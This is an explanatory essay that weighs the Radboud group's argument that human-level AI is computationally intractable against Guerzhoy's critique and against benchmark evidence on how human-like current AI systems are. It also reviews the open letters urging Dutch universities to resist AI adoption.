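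Guerzhoy's remaining barrier is inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Every method needs such a bias because many rules fit any finite set of examples. AlexNet, for instance, looks for the same small visual patterns in every part of a picture. This suits photographs, where the same object can appear anywhere, but it would be useless for scrambled bits.

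A method with almost no useful bias does run into exponential growth. An example is the n-gram model, an old type of language model that counts which word tends to follow a given short sequence of words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ possible five-word sequences, and there could never be enough text to train a model that treats each one as unrelated to the rest. Guerzhoy suspects that van Rooij and colleagues implicitly picture modern language models this way, as systems that need an exponential amount of data. But modern networks generalise across sequences, so the number of possible sequences doesn't determine how much text they need.

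To prove that machine learning fails on human behaviour, then, a theorist would have to compare the biases of actual learning systems with the regularities in human data. There is some reason to expect a partial match. Children learn their language from other people, so a language that was too hard to learn would not survive for long. But children learn with human brains, whose biases may be very different from those of a neural network. Confident optimists have the same problem, since they can't prove that the match is good enough.

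### Is the real task at least as hard?

Van Rooij and colleagues think such details don't matter, for the general reason that Dr. Ingenia works under much better conditions than a real engineer. They therefore conclude that the theorem gives a "reliable lower-bound" on the real difficulty, and call its estimate "a gross underestimation".

The theorem would show that human-level AI cannot be learned if the formal task were easier than the real one in every respect. But the formal task is much harder in one respect, because Dr. Ingenia's method has to work for any distribution, while a real company's method only has to work for human behaviour. Perfect data doesn't compensate for this difference, since Hirahara's scrambled bits are also free of errors and that doesn't make them easier to learn.

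A lower bound of this kind can mislead because it applies to a problem in general, not to each particular case. For example, any method that sorts 1,000 names by comparing two at a time needs at least 8,530 comparisons for some starting orders. This is a theorem, so it will hold for any future method too. But if a list is already in order, 999 comparisons are enough to confirm it.

The size limit also makes the formal task harder than the real one, because AI companies don't have to keep their programs shorter than the description of a single situation.

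Real engineers can also ask questions. In the formal problem Dr. Ingenia only receives samples, but a company can ask people what they would do in a situation it chooses, or which of two answers is better. In some cases this makes learning much easier. Dana Angluin, a learning theorist whom van Rooij and colleagues quote, showed in 1987 that a learner who may ask questions can efficiently learn any finite-state machine. Learning the same machines from random examples alone is as hard as breaking certain kinds of encryption.

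The real task is still harder than the formal one in some ways, because the data are messy, context is missing and people would demand a much higher standard of an AGI. But the formal task is harder in other ways, so its difficulty is not a lower bound for the difficulty of the real one.

### The objection from evolution

Many people first object to the theorem that producing human-level intelligence can't be infeasible, because evolution did it. Guerzhoy turns this into an argument about the assumption that P differs from NP. If physical processes on Earth gave rise to organisms with human-level language, and producing such organisms is intractable as long as P differs from NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Perhaps it did, and anyone wondering about it would have to live on a planet where it happened. But Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P differs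 from NP, as a minority of experts already do, than believe in such a coincidence.

Another possibility is that the problem is intractable in general but the case evolution faced was manageable, a distinction his own critique makes. Evolution also had about four billion years and a whole planet to work with, so it could have succeeded even if the task requires more time and resources than any company could supply.

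Van Rooij and colleagues could add that evolution never had Dr. Ingenia's task of matching samples of human behaviour. It produced a creature whose behaviour then became the standard for "human". Matching a standard that already exists may be far harder. This is a good defence of the claim about human-like AI, but a weaker one for human-level AI, which doesn't have to match people's behaviour.

Members of the group had considered evolution before the theorem. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, a 2019 paper by Rich, van Rooij and others, examines the theory that people get by on a "toolbox" of simple rules of thumb that suit their environment. It proves that adapting such a toolbox to an environment is intractable, even when the toolbox evolves along with the environment. Yet people evidently acquired abilities that work. The real environment may have been one of the easier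 cases, or the theory may leave out something that made adaptation easier. Either explanation could also apply to a machine that learned to do what people do.

Evolution therefore shows that intelligence can arise without a general solution to any NP-hard problem, so a proof that no general solution exists can't settle whether engineers will create intelligence. Evolution doesn't refute the theorem or show that AGI is practical to build.

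### What the authors have said since

The six authors do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. Van Rooij and Guest restated the result in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* in June 2026, nineteen months after his preprint, but did not discuss his objection. The article is short and written for psychologists, so the omission may not mean much. In Radboud University's news item about the article, van Rooij said that even with astronomical resources, technology companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition.

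Guerzhoy's critique does not fully defeat one defence of the 2024 paper. The paper is directed at people who call AGI inevitable, and van Rooij and Guest describe the intuition behind that belief as the idea that, with enough human data, AI systems will eventually approach human-level behaviour. If people believe this because they think a powerful enough learner can learn anything, the theorem is a good answer, because no efficient learner can. Optimists then have to add a claim about human behaviour in particular, for instance that its regularities suit neural networks. That is a fair demand but a fairly mild one, since optimists can point to the performance of systems that engineers have already trained.

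The public claims were stronger than this defence supports. In a September 2024 press release, Radboud University called AGI "impossible" and said that resources would run out before anyone achieved it. The headline's "far from inevitable" was more careful, since something can be far from inevitable and still quite likely. "Impossible" is the wrong word for an intractable problem even by the paper's own account, which describes the task as "possible in principle but provably infeasible". The proof of infeasibility also rests on an unproved assumption about NP-hard problems.

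Van Rooij and Guest have since made the claim about resources more vividly, writing that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI". The sun has about five billion years left. On a machine that does 10¹⁸ steps a second, a method that needs 2ⁿ steps would still be running when the sun dies if n were 117 or more, and so would one that needs n^(log₂ n) steps if n were above about 1,800. In plain text, 1,800 bits is about 225 characters, and most situations in life take longer than that to describe. So the comparison with the sun would be reasonable if learning human behaviour were as hard as learning scrambled bits and the number of steps grew at either of these rates. The theorem establishes neither condition, and ImageNet shows that a large n on its own is no obstacle.

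Guerzhoy doesn't prove, or claim to prove, that AGI is feasible. His 2026 paper sorts doubts about language models by the kind of limit they involve. Some sceptics think human-level language is beyond any computer, or isn't a computational process at all. Others think computing it would take too long, or that the models lack the capacity to represent it. He finds that surprisingly many of these arguments come down to learnability, the view that a suitable program may exist but the models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data. He calls the argument of van Rooij and colleagues a paradigm of this type, and uses it to show why precise statements are useful, since a vaguer version would have been much harder to check.

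Such doubts may still be correct. A company could run out of good data or money long before it built a human-level system, and no theorem rules that out. Guerzhoy expects that any demonstration of a human-level language system would come before a formal proof that one is possible.

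## Are today's AI systems decoys?

AI systems often behave unlike people in careful tests, and to that extent the Radboud group's word "decoy" fits them. The group also expects AI to stay far below human performance, but in mathematics and theoretical physics the best systems now do work that would take a leading expert a day, or that no expert had managed. Test scores can't show whether an AI system works like a mind, because very different processes can produce the same behaviour.

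### What the group predicts

Van Rooij and colleagues think every AI system built in the next few decades will be a decoy, convincing at a glance but wrong on close inspection. They derive this prediction from the Ingenia theorem, whose proof doesn't deal with human behaviour in particular. The prediction could still be right even if the argument for it fails.

They describe a cycle in which someone announces that a system is human-like, a more rigorous test shows that it isn't, and the same thing happens with the next system. They think better systems won't end the cycle, because the errors "cannot be contained to be small".

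One of their examples is abilities that seem to appear suddenly when engineers make a model larger. Rylan Schaeffer and two co-authors argued in 2023 that these jumps often come from how researchers choose to score the model. Suppose a model does sums with five-digit answers. If it gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right about 3 percent of the time. If it gets each digit right 90 percent of the time, that rises to 59 percent. A score that counts only perfect answers makes this steady improvement look like a leap. This is a good reason to distrust reports of sudden leaps, but the model in the example did get better at sums.

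The prediction is hard to refute because the group doesn't name a practical test that would count against it. Whenever a system passes a test, a critic can reply that the test was too easy. The fairest evidence comes from studies that gave people and machines the same task.

### Questions about short texts

Van Rooij and Guest still cite one such study in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* as proof that careful tests expose decoys. In 2024 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues gave seven language models and 400 people the same questions about short texts. A question of this type would be: "Anna thanked Ben, and Carla was thanked by Ben. Did Ben thank Carla?" The researchers asked each question several times, sometimes allowing only a one-word answer and sometimes an answer of any length.

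The researchers collected 26,680 answers. As a group, the models did no better than chance, and they often changed their answers when asked the same question again. People did better, and the models made mistakes that people don't make.

That was strong evidence about the models of the time, but it is weak evidence about those of late 2026. SimpleBench tests for the same weakness with more than 200 multiple-choice questions. They cover everyday reasoning about space, time and social situations, and include trick questions. Its makers designed it so that people without specialist knowledge would beat the best models. Nine people averaged 83.7 percent, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable later reached 81.9 percent. The makers have since crossed out the sentence on their website that says people outperform every model they tested. Nine people are too few to show who is ahead, but the gap used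 to be large and is now small or gone.

So the cycle can also run the other way. Researchers exposed a real weakness, and later models mostly lost it.

### Passing for human

The Turing test measures likeness more directly. In Alan Turing's original game, a judge exchanges messages with a woman and with a man who pretends to be her. A man who wins has shown that he can imitate her side of a conversation, but not that he thinks as she does.

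In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge held two five-minute conversations at the same time, one with a person and one with a machine, and then had to pick the human.

| System | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions | 56% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
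| GPT-4o, as a baseline | 21% |

A perfect imitation would score 50 percent, because judges could only guess. GPT-4.5 scored 73 percent, so even when it succeeded it was not quite humanlike. It must have differed from the real people in some way that judges took for a sign of humanity.

The result also depends on the instructions given to the model. *Who are you?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen in which GPT-4, with the best prompt they found, passed in 49.7 percent of games, while people passed in 66 percent. It also describes a much larger game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a chatbot playing a persona. Players identified their partner correctly in 68 percent of all games, but in only 60 percent of those against a bot.

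None of this is much of a problem for the Radboud group's view. They expect decoys to fool people in casual tests, such as a few minutes of small talk with a stranger.

### The missing disagreement

Survey questions can reveal differences that don't show up in a chat. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), about 400 people and two older models rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent somebody's judgement was, out of 7. Some rated a "Bayesian" judgement, which relies on statistics about groups, and others rated an "egalitarian" one, which treats the groups as equal. The table gives the average rating, with the standard deviation (a measure of how much the ratings vary) in brackets.

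| Who did the rating | Bayesian judgement | Egalitarian judgement |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.49 (1.45) | 6.34 (1.06) |
| GPT-4o | 2.76 (0.66) | 5.99 (1.01) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.01 (0.06) | 7.00 (0.00) |

Both models favour the egalitarian judgement, as people do. But Claude gave it the top rating on every item in all 210 trials, while people disagreed with each other. A psychologist who replaced 200 participants with Claude would get the direction of the effect right but wrongly conclude that everyone agrees.

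The comparison is slightly unfair, since one person who answered the same questions 210 times might also be very consistent. Claude may therefore be more like an individual with firm opinions than a population. But anyone who wants to use AI systems in place of a sample of participants needs them to resemble a population.

The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) has similar findings. It compares nine models' answers with human survey responses on eleven tests, one of which measures how much more often a model repeats its answers than people do. The models fail in different ways, on different tests and with different data, so a researcher can't correct for one known bias and then trust the results.

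These findings support the decoy claim better than the language tests do. They also make the claim less dramatic, because a model that gets the average roughly right but the spread wrong is not "off by light-years", the phrase van Rooij and colleagues use.

### Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments

The most ambitious attempt so far to make a language model behave like people is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They took a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion adjustable settings and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. They left some participants' data out of the training and tested how well Centaur predicted their choices.

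Their measure was the average negative log-likelihood. For each choice, the model gives a probability p to the option the person picked, and its penalty is −ln p. Lower is better, and a coin flip between two options scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44. The established psychological models, designed for particular experiments, averaged 0.56, and Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58.

These numbers are easier to grasp as probabilities:

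e^(−0.44) ≈ 0.64 and e^(−0.56) ≈ 0.57

Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with about 57 percent for the specialised models. It also worked on some modified experiments, such as a version of a familiar task with flying carpets instead of spaceships.

The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that Binz and colleagues never tested Centaur severely. It points out that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, so it behaves in wildly implausible ways when someone makes a simple change to an experiment or gives it an absurd instruction. In a memory test, for instance, the critics found that it could recall 256 digits, while people manage about seven.

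Centaur's results on ordinary experiments make it look very human-like, but the unusual experiments show that it isn't, as the Radboud group would expect. Binz and colleagues' model is still an achievement, because it predicts a wide range of human choices better than the theories psychologists had designed for the purpose.

### Does Centaur meet the theorem's own standard?

The Ingenia theorem only requires a program to do what a human might do slightly more often than chance, and van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems don't meet even that standard.

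That test, as written, doesn't quite work for Centaur. Under the formula, any behaviour counts as human if some person might display it. In an experiment with two options, some people usually choose each one, so every answer counts as human and nothing can beat chance. The formal definition excludes such cases.

The test becomes possible under a stricter rule that counts only the choice a particular participant made as correct. With two or more options, random guessing succeeds at most 50 percent of the time. A program that picks its answers according to Centaur's probabilities would match the participants at least 64 percent of the time. (The 64 percent is a geometric mean, and the ordinary average of the same probabilities can't be lower.) The program would beat chance by at least 14 percentage points, under a rule that is harder to satisfy than the theorem's.

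The margin over chance is easier to see in conversation. Twenty-six letters and a space make about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. Even if a billion of them were sensible replies to a given remark, a random string would be sensible only about once in 4 × 10¹⁹ attempts. A chatbot that replied sensibly to one remark in a hundred would easily beat chance by the required margin.

The older models in Dentella's study failed this kind of standard, since they answered at chance level. But that result covers only one type of question, and the claim is about every existing system and human behaviour in general.

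The group's one technical defence is that the theorem's standard applies as situations grow without limit, and no finite set of experiments can show that a program meets it at every size. That is true, but such experiments can't show that a program fails the standard either. In the situations researchers have examined, the claim that AI does no better than chance is wrong.

### Tide tables

Guest argues that even if Centaur or a better successor predicted human choices perfectly, it still wouldn't explain them. In Radboud University's account of the 2026 article, she compares such systems to tide tables. These tables predict ebb and flood without explaining them, and people used them long before anyone knew that the moon's gravity causes the tides.

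The article applies the same reasoning to brain data, arguing that a correlation between activity in a neural network and activity in a brain does not show that the two work alike. The parts of a digital clock correlate with the parts of an analogue one because both keep time, but the two clocks work in completely different ways. Different mechanisms can produce the same result, which philosophers call multiple realisability.

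Van Rooij and Guest add that performing a laboratory task isn't the same as having a capacity. Psychologists use simple tasks to study decision making, for example, but a good model of the task may not extend to the decisions people make outside the laboratory.

Psychologists outside the group have raised similar worries. In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice (2024) warns that scientists who apply machine learning often treat a model optimised for prediction as if it were an explanation.

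The tide comparison somewhat understates what Centaur can do. A tide table for Rotterdam is useless in Lisbon, but Centaur can predict behaviour in some experiments it wasn't trained on, so it must have picked up regularities that a simple list would miss. Predictions can also help people find explanations. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to find where a simpler model of human choice went wrong, then improved that model, which people can understand. This is a sensible use of an unexplained predictor, and it doesn't depend on believing that Centaur is a mind.

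Some researchers at Radboud and the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics go further than Guest's comparison, arguing in *On Models, Prediction, and Scientific Roles Thereof* (2026) that nobody should require computational models in psychology to provide numerical predictions. A model can be useful without them, for example by showing that a proposed mechanism couldn't work. But if two theories both pass that check and neither predicts anything, it is hard to see how anyone could choose between them.

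An essay in the neuroscience publication The Transmitter raises the opposite problem. If an AI system's predictions lead to drugs that reach the brain and to electrical stimulation that stops seizures, do we still need to understand why they work? A patient with epilepsy may reasonably not care, but a psychologist who wants to explain behaviour would still have to explain it even if a system could predict it perfectly.

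### Makeism and the alternative

Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, in *Modern Alchemy*, split makeism into three claims:

1. People can remake cognition in a computer.
2. Remaking it would mean that they can explain it.
3. They can't explain it without remaking it.

They find the second claim in the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 1995 that building a system can prove that someone has figured out how the human mechanism works. Another philosopher, Marcin Miłkowski, came closer to the third claim in 2013, when he wrote that scientists can be sure they understand a mechanism only if they replicate it in a different medium.

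Their main historical example is porcelain. Chinese potters had perfected it by the fourteenth century, and European buyers later wanted it so much that governments sent spies to learn the recipe. Imitators tried glass, soapstone and animal bones. In 1708 the alchemist Johann Böttger made true porcelain in Saxony, and in 1794 Josiah Spode in England produced bone china, which contains ash from cattle bones and is whiter than other kinds.

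Guest and colleagues think many neuroscientists are wrong to treat similarity between a neural network and a brain as evidence that the two compute in the same way. Bone china looks like Chinese porcelain but has a different recipe, so a potter who can make bone china hasn't discovered how potters in China make porcelain.

The story also shows that the first two claims are independent. Europeans succeeded in making porcelain, even though they learned nothing about the original recipe from one of their best versions. Engineers could likewise build a human-level AI without psychologists learning anything about people from it. The group rejects the first claim because of the Ingenia theorem, but its objection to the second doesn't depend on the theorem and is much stronger.

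Van Rooij and colleagues recommend replacing makeism with the kind of tractability analysis that van Rooij had long applied to psychology. A scientist specifies exactly which inputs a capacity takes and which outputs it should produce, then revises the theory if no method could produce those outputs with realistic resources.

According to one type of theory, which van Rooij and others analysed in 2008, people understand an analogy between two stories by finding the best match between their characters. If each story has ten characters, there are 3,628,800 ways to pair them all up, and if each has twenty, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A scientist can look for a shortcut, or try to prove that none works in general. If she proves it, she might restrict the theory to stories with few characters. The new version predicts that people lose track as the number of characters grows, and she can test that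 in an experiment without anyone having to write a program that understands stories.

The group accepts some computer simulations. For instance, a researcher can damage a simulated network to see whether a proposed mechanism could produce patients' symptoms. A match would show that the mechanism is possible, but not that the brain uses it, because other mechanisms might produce the same symptoms.

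The approach is sound, and psychologists can adopt it whether or not AGI is near, but it has been better at exposing bad theories than at supplying good ones. The group admits that the approach is slow and thinks science can't go any faster. That last point is less certain, since AI systems can now help with the proofs the approach depends on.

### Mathematics and physics in autumn 2026

AI systems can be extremely capable despite all their differences from people. The Radboud group's claims about human-*level* AI therefore need a separate test.

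On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

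Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Alpöge. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started with an easier setting and then chose where to take the search next, hoping to combine two ideas there. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is therefore better evidence that AI can contribute to mathematics at the highest level than that it can replace mathematicians.

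The proof is also nothing like what a person would write. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, notes that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they have no useful explanation of why. Guest could fairly compare the proof to a tide table, although a proof, unlike a tide table, gives certainty.

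A fixed set of problems gives a better idea of how often a system succeeds than famous problems do. FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI. When it appeared in late 2024, the leading models solved less than 2 percent of them. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score in September 2026 at 94 percent.

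*TheoPhysEval* (2026) does something similar for theoretical physics. It consists of unpublished research problems, so a model can't have memorised the answers, and AI systems may use the tools a physicist would have. It also includes problems that AI could already solve, which many tests exclude. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of less than three dollars. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. Several answers that the graders first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the human solutions contained errors.

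Scores on older physics tests had become hard to interpret for the same reason. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts regraded the answers and found that some tests were faulty and that models scored close to the maximum on the leading ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that such fields are narrow, like chess. This is somewhat convincing for Lean proofs, where a program can check each step against fixed rules. It is less convincing for physics problems in ordinary language, where the solver has to decide which methods and approximations apply. The group also includes reasoning and problem solving in its own list of capacities that machine learning can't capture.

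They could also say that AI solves these problems in an unhuman way. That may be true, but a system can be useful or dangerous without resembling a person. Van Rooij's statement that technology companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition doesn't fit AI's results in mathematics and physics. A full AGI would also have to handle everything else that people do, and success in these two fields doesn't show that AI can.

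### Simple questions that still cause trouble

Four days after the Riemann announcement, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find straightforward. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

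The questions come in families of four that are closely related. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers counted a family as passed only if a model was right four times out of four, the average fell to 85.8 percent, with a range of 80.5 to 92.4 percent across the five models.

Part of that drop is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will be right four times in a row with probability

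0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885

or 88.5 percent of the time. The actual average is only slightly lower. The stricter score matters to someone who wants to give a model a long job without supervision, since small error rates add up. But it doesn't reveal a large hidden weakness in the best models, and a person who made a careless mistake in 3 percent of answers would show a similar drop.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but miscounts coffee mugs has a combination of strengths and weaknesses that no human mathematician has. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which failure would be surprising, so the test probably exaggerates how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The failures are still good evidence that even very capable systems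 are not human-like.

### What a higher score wouldn't settle

Even if next year's models answer all 544 questions correctly, their true error rate on questions of that kind could still be as high as about half a percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. No test score could therefore refute the group's statement that AI will be "wrong in exponentially many situations", because even very rare errors can be that numerous.

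A benchmark also can't test human-likeness across everything people do, because it can only sample some tasks and people keep inventing new ones. Researchers could make the group's prediction more testable by agreeing in advance on a broad set of tasks, with people's averages, disagreements and typical mistakes as the standard. A system that matched all of these would be strong, though not conclusive, evidence against the prediction.

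Whether AI systems have minds is harder still to settle. Different processes can produce the same capacity (multiple realisability), as when a digital clock tells the time without the gears of an analogue one. Optimists therefore can't infer a human-like process from human-like answers, nor can critics infer from an unfamiliar process that the capacity is missing. To call a system a decoy in the sense that it has no mind, the group would need to explain what reasoning or understanding requires and give evidence that the system lacks it.

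## What do the open letters ask of universities, and why?

Van Rooij posted *Against automated plagiarism* at the end of December 2022 and the blog post *Stop feeding the hype and start resisting* in January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Plagiarism software looks for passages that match existing texts, but ChatGPT wrote new ones each time, so universities had no easy way to detect its use. In *How should Radboud University handle ChatGPT*, an article in the Radboud magazine Voxweb, one expert compared the chatbot to an uncle who talks at every birthday party about subjects he knows nothing about. The expert said this was why van Rooij and the American linguist Emily Bender called it a parrot.

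The title of van Rooij's post raises the question of who feeds the hype, and she later answered that academics do too. In the September 2025 position paper, she and her co-authors complain that the technology industry is "sometimes even speaking through us" when it persuades students that they need its products. By then the campaign was also making demands of universities.

### The letter of June 2025

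The *Open Letter* of 27 June 2025 addresses the boards of Dutch universities and of universities of applied sciences, which teach more vocational degrees. Fifteen of its 31 authors work at Radboud, and the rest work at seven other universities and two universities of applied sciences. About two thirds of the 31 work in computing, AI or the study of digital technology, so most of them know the field.

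The letter's website, last updated on 7 July 2026, lists 2,078 signatures, of which 1,919 are verified. Signatories describe their own jobs, and nobody has published a count by field. The signatories shown are mostly lecturers, professors and PhD candidates, in subjects from computer science to human geography, but they include a secondary-school teacher of Dutch, a lawyer in Amsterdam and a philosopher in Antwerp. The total therefore doesn't show what share of Dutch academics agree.

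The authors ask the boards to do five things:

1. Resist AI in the universities' own software, "from Microsoft to OpenAI to Apple".
2. Ban AI in student assignments, as universities ban essay mills (businesses that write essays for money).
3. Stop treating AI hype, and what the authors call the industry's lies, as normal.
4. Strengthen the freedom of staff to enforce these principles in their teaching, their research and the computer systems they have to use.
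5. Support critical thinking about AI, in discussions free from the conflicts of interest that industry funding causes.

The opening paragraph adds a sixth request, that universities reconsider "any direct financial relationships" with AI companies. The wording is mild, since a board could satisfy it by reviewing a contract and deciding to keep it.

The ban is the most concrete demand. The stated reason is that academic training exists to develop skills for dealing with new problems, rather than to solve the problem at hand quickly. For example, a first-year student writes an essay on the causes of the Dutch Revolt to learn how to weigh evidence and build an argument, so having a chatbot write it defeats the purpose even if the essay is excellent.

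The comparison with essay mills works well for that case, but less well for a student who asks a chatbot to quiz her before an exam, which no essay mill would do. The ban's wording covers assignments, so it may not apply to her.

Enforcing a ban is harder, because somebody has to police it, and the authors write that it isn't their role "either to police or promote cheating". Guest, who posts as olivia@scholar.social, tells academics that nobody can detect plagiarism automatically. If so, a university would have to trust its students or move more assessment into supervised rooms, and the authors don't choose between these.

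The fourth demand is also narrower than it looks, because it would protect only the freedom to enforce the authors' principles. A lecturer who wants students to use a chatbot in an assignment and then critique its answer could also appeal to academic freedom, but the second demand would forbid the assignment.

The authors give two reasons for keeping AI out of university software: it would corrupt the universities' own processes, and it would give away data for training models that are "not only useless to us, but also harmful". But a contract can forbid training on that data. It is also hard to call the models useless now that AI systems solve research problems in physics, though the demand doesn't depend on that claim, because a useful tool can still do more harm than good.

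The authors also argue that language models are "unconcerned with truth", so their output is at best true by accident. That is too strong for the best current systems, which are right far too often for it to be an accident. The authors make a better argument about sources, which they say chatbot text generally lacks. Scholars want to know where a claim came from so that they can check it and credit whoever found it.

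### Tobacco, petroleum and research money

Fifteen of the letter's authors and three colleagues gave their reasons at greater length in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (Guest, Suarez and colleagues, September 2025). The paper began by comparing AI to tobacco, combustion engines and social media, which society adopted uncritically and now has trouble controlling. The abstract of the revised 2026 version, published in the journal *Digital Culture and Education*, draws the comparison with the logic of the tobacco and petroleum industries.

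This comparison is partly about how industry funding can distort science. In Radboud University's *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*, Guest says that the tobacco industry long cited university research it had funded as evidence that its products were healthy. Van Rooij adds that the AI industry also funds a lot of academic research on AI, which creates a risk of the same distortion.

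A company can influence research without anyone falsifying a result. Suppose it pays for a study of whether a chatbot tutor helps first-year students, and the researchers compare the chatbot with no tutor. Nobody funds a comparison with extra human tutors. The finding may be correct and still mislead a board deciding how to spend its teaching budget.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) had already compared the influence of large tobacco and technology companies on academia. Its references include a Reuters report that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research. The report is evidence of a motive to shape the science, but it concerns Google's own employees, who are in a different position from university researchers with Google grants.

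Guest goes further in her posts and counts any use of a language model as a conflict of interest. By that standard, a great many researchers have one. They could easily declare it, which is the usual remedy. But if the fifth demand meant excluding everyone with a conflict, only people who don't use language models could take part in the debate about chatbots.

The other part of the comparison is about the products, and there tobacco is a poor match. Cigarettes do a smoker's studies no good, and they kill many of the people who use them as intended. The harm a chatbot does depends much more on what someone uses it for. Bans on smoking in public places also rest largely on the harm that smoke does to other people, whereas a student who lets a chatbot write her essay mostly harms herself. (Her classmates lose something too, if employers stop trusting the degree.)

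Petroleum is a better comparison because it is useful, it does serious damage, and its producers have had reasons to play that damage down. But people who accept this usually conclude that universities should cut their ties with oil companies and burn less oil over time, though hardly anyone concludes that professors must never use it.

### "AI" as a word that sells

The authors put "AI" in quotation marks because, they say, the term originally named a field of study and can now mean almost anything, including a piece of software. They argue that companies use phrases such as "generative AI" to dazzle people and avoid scrutiny.

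The term "AI" covers both software that predicts the shapes of proteins and a chatbot that drafts emails. If a vendor tells a university board that AI is transforming biology and then offers it the chatbot, the board may credit the chatbot with the protein software's achievements. The board would be less likely to make this mistake if it asked which program the claim was about, what task it performed, and what it was being compared with.

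The claim that such phrases dazzle "by design" is less convincing for "generative". Researchers in statistics were already using the word before marketing departments adopted it. They call a model generative if it can produce new examples of the kind of data it describes, while other models only sort examples into categories.

The objection also applies to the campaigners' own ban. If "AI" has no fixed meaning, a student can't tell from a ban on AI in assignments whether she may use a spelling checker, a translation program or a search engine that puts a generated summary above its results. Elsewhere the letter lists chatbots, large language models "and related products", which is clearer but still leaves some of these cases open, so a faculty adopting the ban would have to write its own list of banned tools.

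Guest and colleagues also reject several of the industry's framings, including the idea that the present wave of enthusiasm is unlike any before it. *70 years of AI hype* (2025) collects some of their paper's historical quotations. In 1955 the organisers of a summer workshop at Dartmouth College proposed that ten people spend two months finding out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance in at least one of these. In 1985 the writer Tom Athanasiou complained that the culture of AI "thrives on exaggeration and refuses to examine its own failures".

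These quotations show that people have made confident forecasts about AI for decades, and that the early ones were far too optimistic about how long progress would take. They are weaker evidence about the present, because machines now use language and solve problems that only people could solve in 1955. Someone could therefore read the same history as one of predictions that came true decades late.

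The letter also objects to the assumption that all students cheat with chatbots, or that all students need them. It accuses companies of calling students lazy in order to sell to their teachers. Guest says that many students would favour a ban.

### Deskilling

The campaigners' main educational argument concerns deskilling, which means losing a skill or failing to acquire it because a tool does the work. Guest says that students who learn through automation, without learning how and why things work, "won't be able to solve problems when something actually breaks".

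The letter's reading list includes a classic 1983 paper on this, *Ironies of automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. It describes industrial plants where designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to step in when something goes wrong. The operator no longer practises by doing the routine work and gradually loses the skill that stepping in requires, but needs more skill than before because emergencies are the hardest part of the job.

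A student is worse off than Bainbridge's operator in one way, because the operator once had the skill. Someone who has never written an argument without help may not notice a flaw in the chatbot's argument.

This is a good reason to keep AI away from the skill an assignment is meant to teach, but a weaker reason to ban it from the whole assignment, as the letter does. A chemistry student who writes her own analysis and has a chatbot correct her grammar loses some practice in English, which her lecturer may not care about.

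### Adoption without consent

In the first version of their abstract, Guest and colleagues complain that software updates arrive "seamlessly and non-consensually", that Microsoft Office comes with chatbots, and that they, their students and their employers have had no say. They add that universities don't treat rejecting AI in teaching and research as a valid position. Andrea Reyes Elizondo, a Leiden-based co-author, planned to make the case in a February 2026 seminar. Leiden University's announcement, *Against the Uncritical Adoption of ‘AI’ Technologies in Academia* (2026), lists academics, students and support staff as having no say, but omits employers.

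The shorter list makes more sense. University boards sign the software contracts, which is why the campaigners wrote to them. A board can ask which features the university can switch off, even if it has little influence over what Microsoft develops.

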